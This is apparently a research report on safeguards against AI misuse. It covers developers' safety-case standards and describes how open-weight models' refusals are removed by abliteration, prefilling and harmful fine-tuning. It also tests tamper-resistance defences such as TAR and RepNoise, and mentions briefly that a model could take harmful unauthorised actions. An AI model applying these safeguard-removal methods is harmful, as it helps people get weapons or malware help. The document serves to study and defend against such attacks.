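Detection is harder to measure, because a developer can't count the misuse it misses. Anthropic found misuse by spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, among others, between December 2025 and August 2026, as WDBO reported. It also found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases show that monitoring catches some dangerous users, but they don't show what share.

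A safeguard can also fail without an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months, from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the gap is not evidence that any of them exploited it. But the safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the safeguards will stay in place, and supports this mainly with the developer's own procedures and the claim that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. Red-teaming the classifiers wouldn't have exposed this gap, because they weren't running on the contractors' chats.

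### What counts as sufficient

The three leading developers each express their limit in a phrase that somebody has to interpret. None has adopted a public numerical limit like the one Clymer and colleagues propose.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Because the standard is reliable and sustained circumvention, a jailbreak that works only once, or for a few days before the developer fixes it, need not defeat the argument. For models that could replace rare experts in designing new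 weapons, the safeguards should hold up against well-funded teams too.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For known kinds of weapons, the company plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, bug bounties and other measures. It also expects to meet the higher recommended standard but does not guarantee it. The classifier minimum is not very demanding by current standards, since later testing found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the initial design.

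OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These must be in place before a model with High capability is deployed, and also during development if the model reaches Critical capability, even if the company has no plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, advises on which safeguards are necessary.

Astra was the first test of the Critical rule. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that Astra might qualify, and on September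 1 it confirmed that Astra did.

OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious people using Astra and Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. It delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more reliably, and set stricter limits on what higher-risk accounts could do. It also added monitoring that can stop a task, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the new monitoring's overhead at about 20% of compute.

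On this basis OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its announcement gives refusal rates and describes the layers, but doesn't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed or how much harm would result. The judgement may be right, but an outsider can't check it from those figures the way they could check a calculation like the one above. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the standard does sometimes hold up a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage of development, and requires a safety review before the next.

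Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research paper rather than a set of release rules, explicitly calls for safety cases. The goal is to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", a phrase that leaves as much room for judgement as the other two.

The standards differ most in how they treat other companies. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk of its models, but it may also argue that their marginal risk is low. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defends the change on balance, arguing that it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

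### Objections and replies

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the optimistic view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a weapon depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them. On this view, suppression is ordinary safety engineering. Engineers in other fields also work with parts that sometimes fail, so they measure the failures, add further layers of protection and repair what breaks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and persistent critic, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that for today's systems "safeguards do solve most of the problems".

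One objection is that red-teaming gives only a lower bound on what attackers can do. If testers break a safeguard in 30 hours, a similar attacker can too, but somebody with a better idea may need only three. If the testers fail, that is little evidence that people with more money or different tools would also fail.

Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it wrote at the time that it might one day face attackers "more sophisticated than what we can simulate" with its existing methods. By October 2026, it had an automated system to compare with the bounties it had run on its biology classifiers since April. Across 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other.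 It took 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months.

So months of paid human effort had produced too low an estimate of what an attacker could do with good automation. Supporters can fairly reply that Anthropic found this out itself and can now fix the weaknesses the system finds. Clymer and colleagues would also have the red team keep working after release and buy jailbreaks on black markets, so that it learns of new methods at about the same time as attackers do. This helps more against novices, who mostly depend on methods that others have found, than against a well-funded group that builds its own tools and keeps them secret.

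Critics also object that developers judge their own safety arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what a good argument is. The complaint is accurate about formal power, since Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If marginal risk plays a major part in the argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers models that can automate much of AI research and omits so much that readers couldn't judge it for themselves. The trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 risk report notes that the trust had not requested one.

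Anthropic partly agrees with the critics, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Companies have begun to give outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four evaluators "deep access" to its models and internal systems. But according to ITPro, their first assignments mostly concern whether models pursue aims of their own and whether OpenAI would notice, so they will reveal less about how easily a person can get past the safeguards. Outsiders already run tests of that kind, and FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini show why these tests are useful. However, a company can still decide for itself that its safeguards are sufficient after seeing such results.

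The hardest objection to answer is that repairing safeguards after each failure works only if the early failures are survivable. This approach works for most cybercrime, where developers can learn from many small incidents. But a successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and it might be the first clear sign that a safeguard had failed.

Supporters can answer that a developer can learn about weaknesses before an attack, from jailbreaks that testers report, suspicious requests and simulations. They can add that most plans to build a weapon would leave traces over weeks. This evidence helps measure how often the safeguards fail, but the chance that a failure leads to mass deaths remains an expert's guess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how difficult it is to make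 them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave attacks that develop faster than a developer can respond as an open problem. Quick repairs achieve almost nothing against such threats, so the developer has to show that attackers will almost never get through or that the model lacks the knowledge they want.

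## Why refusal fails once the weights are public

The case for a hosted model's safety depends on every request passing through the developer's computers. Publishing the weights lets anyone run a copy without account checks, classifiers or monitoring, which would otherwise require stealing the weights. Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the download, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

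### What the developer loses

Attacks are easier to develop, as well as harder to notice, when the developer can't monitor how the model is used. Each jailbreak attempt on a hosted model may alert its developer, but someone with the weights on their own machine can fail repeatedly without anyone finding out.

The developer cannot fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so a method for bypassing refusal keeps working for as long as anyone has a copy. The developer can release a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to switch.

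### One altered copy serves everyone

One person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and upload the result. Anyone who downloads that copy gets a model that no longer refuses, without having to repeat the work or know how to do it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces how these copies spread. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Most people who altered models published only one, but three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions. Deleting an original does little to limit access to the model, because copies remain under other accounts and on other platforms. Acting against the largest producers of compressed versions would affect more of the supply, but when one of the top three disappeared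 from Hugging Face, copies of its models survived elsewhere, according to the report.

Hugging Face removes some altered models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October the platform took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from Z.ai. The developer who altered it had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other altered models from the same developer stayed up. The platform's policy bans models designed for breaking into systems, and a model altered only to stop refusing requests may not fit that description. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models the survey identified.

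Some users don't need a computer that can run the model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a start-up that sells access to altered models, including GLM-5.3, through a browser or an API. The company offers customers a moderation layer to set their own limits, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks. An open-weight model can thus be hosted again, this time by a company that has deliberately removed the refusals.

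### Why refusal is easy to take out

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence. The cheap attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, yet fine-tuning on a hundred or fewer harmful examples largely undid it. The models then complied with harmful requests that were not among the examples. So few examples can't have taught the models about many different kinds of harm. They must mostly have stopped the models from refusing to use what they had already learned.

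A year later, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found part of the reason inside the models. One can treat a model's internal activity at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of 13 open chat models, the researchers found a single direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous".

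Anyone with the weights can make the erasure permanent, a technique now called abliteration. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, and they needed no further training or examples of harmful answers. After the change, the largest Llama 3 model they tested scored 79.8% on a test of general knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell by 2.3 points. This fits the wrapper finding by Jain and colleagues, since removing refusal left the underlying capabilities almost intact.

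A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each rather than a single shared one, although steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Making a model better at recognising harmful requests therefore won't help much if an attacker can stop that recognition from leading to refusal.

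Newer models have not become reliably harder to alter, either. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release. After editing, the newer model kept up to 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one in some cases and up to 37 points more in others, depending on the pair and the type of edit. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and because Young gave each edit the same limited search budget, an attacker with more time might do better. Researchers have also trained models specifically to resist tampering, but Young warns that it is easy to overstate how durable such defences are.

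### How far altered models have spread

Financial Times journalists used a free abliteration tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, altered models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

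The Financial Times also reported figures from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool. He said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Weidmann has an interest in showing that his software is popular, and the newspaper did not report checking his numbers. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model.

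Other people have also counted thousands of altered models, but they don't agree on what to count. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a figure from National Public Radio (NPR), the American broadcaster. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives a simple count of search results. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives the largest figure, which comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit.

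| Where the figure appears | Period | What it covers on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Uncensored models, made by any method | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original altered models, without compressed copies | 3,471 |
| WXXI News | 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |
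| CBS News | 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |
| CBS News, from Tech Against Terrorism | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

The tenfold rise NPR reported is evidence that abliteration has spread, but it probably overstates growth in the total number of altered models. People had already made thousands by fine-tuning, and some of the increase may come from people switching to abliteration. Weidmann's total may also include repackaged copies, since data from 10a Labs imply that people published only about 1,500 new originals, by all methods, in the four and a half months after his tool appeared. Alternatively, production may have risen very quickly after early March.

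His tool seems to have increased the supply. People published about 89 original altered models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. But the number of new programs built on such models had begun to rise months earlier, when a popular platform made them easier to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these programs on GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware. A language model made these classifications, and nobody checked them against human judgement.

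### Compliance and real help

These figures show that people can easily get a model that complies, but not whether its answers give them real help. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* says that a model's capability limits the help it could give, while its safeguards determine what it shares. Removing refusals can make all of that help available, but it doesn't make the model more capable.

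Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for safety before abliteration and about 3 after it. The second score means almost total compliance, but the organisation says its test does not measure "whether a person could act on" the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

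The Financial Times example has the same limitation. The original Llama refused a question about the lethal dose of the poison ricin, and the altered version answered it. That dose is already in the published toxicology literature, and knowing it doesn't enable anyone to make ricin.

Young collects evidence that compliance can rise much faster than competence. In one experiment, an edit raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but a model's score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, altered coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. The number of altered models is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows how capable they are, and many are small enough to run on a laptop.

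*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, was about as capable at cyber tasks as a leading closed model released four months earlier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its more capable successor, GLM-5.3, on known flaws in a browser component, and that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users that spring, succeeded in 56.

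An exploit either works or doesn't, so a working exploit is much better evidence of real help than a chatbot's answer about poison. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Kumari reports that an abliterated GLM-5.3 could still do most normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might therefore emphasise these weaknesses, but Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They acknowledge that defenders can use these abilities too.

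Some requests cause harm whenever a model complies, even if the model has no expert knowledge. In the tests with Alice, for example, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote sexual stories about children. An altered model can also encourage someone who is planning violence. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR that the cheerful way some of these models praise a plan to build a bomb worried him more than the information they provide. An isolated person might take that praise seriously even if the instructions were useless.

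### What refusal still does

Most people who use an open-weight model have no reason to alter it, and for them refusal training works much as it does in a hosted model. Tech Against Terrorism found that unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. Falcon3-7B, a small open model that scored 99, refused to help a self-declared terrorist make a fake charity look legitimate and suggested volunteering for a real one. Such refusals protect against people who ask on impulse and children who don't understand the danger, but they do less against people prepared to lie. When the testers claimed to be researchers instead of terrorists, one open-weight model helped seven to eight times as often.

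Refusal also adds a step, since a person has to learn that altered models exist and find one. That may stop someone with a passing interest, but it won't delay a determined person for long when these models are free and easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism says altered versions of popular models appear within three days of release.

Refusal matters most in products built on open-weight models. A company that uses Llama for a homework app gets a model that already declines many dangerous requests, and its customers can't remove the refusals because the company controls the copy they use. The company can also add its own filters and monitoring, as the developer of any hosted model would. But it can weaken the refusals by accident if it fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data. Qi and colleagues warn that a school chatbot fine-tuned like this could become unsafe without its maker noticing,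 so the company has to test the refusals again before releasing the model to customers.

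## Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have spent several years trying to build an open-weight model that stays safe when other people train it on data of their choosing. If the model's refusals survived that training, companies that fine-tune it would have less to worry about, and anyone who wanted to remove the refusals would find it harder.

Enough training can undo any safeguard, so *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who uses far less compute than pretraining requires, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning.

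Some tamper-resistance methods protect refusal, so that the model still declines harmful requests after tampering. Others aim to suppress knowledge, so that even a model fine-tuned on biology text can't answer questions about dangerous viruses. Protecting refusal leaves the virology knowledge in the model, where anyone who finds another way around the refusals can use it.

### RMU and circuit breaking

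Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) with the WMDP benchmark. RMU trains the model to shift its internal activity in some layers towards a random position when it processes hazardous text, while keeping that activity where it was for ordinary text. When the subject is virology, later layers then receive something close to noise, and the model's answers are little better than guesses.

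Circuit breaking redirects a model's internal activity on harmful inputs instead of scrambling it. Training pushes that activity until it lies at right angles to the original model's activity on the same inputs, which disrupts the processing that leads to a harmful answer. Developers can use circuit breaking to protect a model's refusals or restrict its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have combined it with data filtering.

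Neither RMU nor circuit breaking resisted fine-tuning well. Tamirisa and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to run the biology test that Li and colleagues had not reported. RMU cut the model's biology score by 39 points, and fine-tuning attacks restored 34 of those points on average. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on a circuit-broken model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary chat model.

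### Attacking the model during training

Tamirisa and colleagues designed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to make a safeguard last. TAR starts with a safeguard much like RMU, which maps hazardous text to random activity. It then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the main experiments. It fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how safe the result still is. Then it adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same kind of attack will do less damage.

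In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over attacks drawn from it, and $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights after one of these attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model is unsafe on the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$, which for biology consists of hazardous text. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is high when the unattacked model predicts the harmless text in $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ badly, or when its internal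 activity on that text drifts from what it was before the loop began. The coefficients $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$, which were 4 and 1 for biology, set how much each loss counts.

Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ would carry through all 64 steps of an attack would require too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore uses an approximation, calculating the correction at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

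How long the protection lasted depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's error large, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. The effect lasted when they instead trained the model so that, once attacked, it would be as uncertain as possible about the next word. For the version of TAR that protects refusal, they trained the model so that it would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer after an attack.

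The researchers tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give 25%.

| Model | General knowledge | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR's starting safeguard alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
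| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Most of the resistance comes from the training loop, since the starting safeguard collapsed under attack without it. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 13 points, which few developers would accept. Users could still fine-tune the model for other subjects. Training on economics text raised its economics score by five points and its biology score by only two. However, if users' data contains text like the material TAR suppresses, the whole model may perform poorly afterwards, which would make it awkward for a biology laboratory to use.

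TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

### Retesting the first claims

The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activity on harmful questions towards random noise, and made a similar claim for it. The paper reported that RepNoise was the only defence to resist every attack consistently, and that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked both claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

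Qi and colleagues repeated the original attack on the published RepNoise model with the same code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. They ran the attack five times, and the shuffling was enough to make the defence fail. It could also defeat TAR. In further tests, they found that the defences could look much weaker with a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, slightly different settings, or a small change to the format of the test questions.

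Tamirisa and colleagues found that a bug had made the software ignore the random seeds they set, so the orders they tested were all among those that TAR had used in training. They also found hazardous text in the supposedly harmless training data, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. In their revised paper, which includes the scores above, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. In five repeats of one attack, the defence held for 500 steps and then became erratic. A test that checks a model only before and after an attack can miss this kind of change. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, tracks the model throughout fine-tuning.

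Chance can also decide which of two defences looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence called BECON. Across three random seeds of one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. The main comparison used only the first seed, the only one where RepNoise did better.

Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but as far as Casper and colleagues know, no defence has withstood more than several hundred steps when other researchers attacked it. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because one step usually covers a batch of examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps amount to 9,600 examples. However, TAR's claimed resistance shrank tenfold even when measured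 in steps. Resisting thousands of steps would still add little to an attacker's expenses, since Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Facts that survive unlearning

The number of training steps is also hard to interpret. If a model relearns a fact after 100 steps, the fact may have been there all along, or the attacker may have taught it again. Jain and colleagues could tell which had happened by comparing their small models with a control that had never learned the skill, but pretraining a large control model is expensive. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a cheaper test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

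To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, researchers make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years in which various events took place. They then retrain it on four fifths of those facts and test it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event shouldn't help anyone guess the year of another, so the retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts. If the model starts to get them right, they must still have been in its weights.

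They also define what full removal would mean. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should look no different. The retraining test estimates whether this condition holds, since high accuracy on the held-out facts rules it out.

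Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to increase its error on the unwanted text, and the other trains it on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would keep this figure above zero, but far below 88%. Even with RMU strong enough to ruin the model's general ability, retraining brought back much of its knowledge of dates.

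The results were different for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning. They taught the model invented people and birthdays, then had it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate fell below 35%, which may be little more than guessing, but for RMU it remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is more superficial and therefore easier to reverse, and cite the wrapper finding by Jain and colleagues. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model may therefore greatly overestimate how much their method removes.

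The test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone, because each fact might be hidden differently. It also works only for separate facts, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as coding. Still, its results give good reason to treat RMU and the other methods as suppression. One proposed remedy is to train a fresh model on the unlearned model's answers, so that knowledge hidden in the old weights doesn't carry over.

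### TamperBench

By 2026 there were dozens of defences, but their developers had tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence: TAR, circuit breaking, an extension of it called CRL, and two methods, ReFAT and LAT, that simulate attacks on the model's internal activity during training.

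Two of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as a careless developer might. Three fine-tuned it on harmful data, one of them using data in other languages. Three more combined harmful fine-tuning with jailbreaking techniques, and the last disturbed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for each pairing of model and attack over 40 trials. They counted only results in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack could produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. One model's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized only for harmfulness.

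StrongREJECT scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. These scores show that none of the defences kept a model from complying in detail. They don't establish that the answers were correct, since a confident but useless recipe could also score well.

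Of the defenses, TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness the most, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. CRL preserved the model's general ability but lowered worst-case harmfulness only from 0.88 to 0.87. It helped somewhat more against harmless fine-tuning, where it lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26, so it may have some value for developers who weaken refusals by accident.

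Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to each of three models, producing another 21 defended models to attack. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still complied. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

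Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tuned two of them against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But after a full-strength version of the same kind of fine-tuning, every tuned model still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Testing only the weaker attack would have made Booster look successful.

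Larger models seem no safer. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a benchmark score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version (higher is less safe). But the benchmark covers defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, so its results don't carry over to models that never learned the dangerous material.

### A simpler attack

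Most of this work assumes that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested two such methods, abliteration and prefilling, on defended models. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

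They attacked TAR and SEAM. SEAM arranges the weights so that fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers also ruins its general competence. Abliteration involves no fine-tuning, so it does not trigger this protection. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration.

| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary chat model | With SEAM | With TAR |
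|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

Prefilling added much less, at most 9 points for any of these models. The abliteration figures somewhat overstate an attacker's likely success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version worked. But with only ten versions, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate against SEAM was still between 70% and 96%.

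TAR's results are less clear. It seems to have resisted abliteration better than SEAM, with a 33% attack success rate on HarmBench, but another table in the same paper gives 77%. The rate on BeaverTails was 26% at first and 83% in a later experiment, perhaps because the researchers trained the models differently. They also used the version of TAR that protects refusal, and simulated shorter attacks than in the original work. We can therefore learn little from their results about the version that targets biological knowledge, for which Tamirisa and colleagues had made their main claims.

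Kuo and colleagues argue that the designers of these defences wrongly assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. Pretraining has already given the model much of the knowledge, they argue, so the attacker needs only to get past the refusals. They propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which follows TAR's approach but simulates abliteration instead of fine-tuning in the inner loop. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. The best combination they tested was ART with TAR, which had success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. They don't claim that this solves the problem.

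An early version of TAR failed against attackers who fine-tuned it on harmless text and then on biology, which raised its biology score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short attack of this kind to the training, the score after such attacks was 29.7%. Developers can evidently fix a weakness once they know about it, but the improvement is evidence of resistance to that attack and similar ones, and only weak evidence of resistance to new kinds. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider variety of attacks might produce more general resistance, though they acknowledge that there may be a limit to what any method applied after pretraining can do.

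Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, and compare this with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's defence might similarly be rated to withstand 500 steps of fine-tuning with stated methods and data. That rating would be accurate but less useful than the safe's, because 15 minutes may be long enough for someone to catch a burglar, whereas a person who has downloaded a model can use any tools and take as long as they need.

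## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

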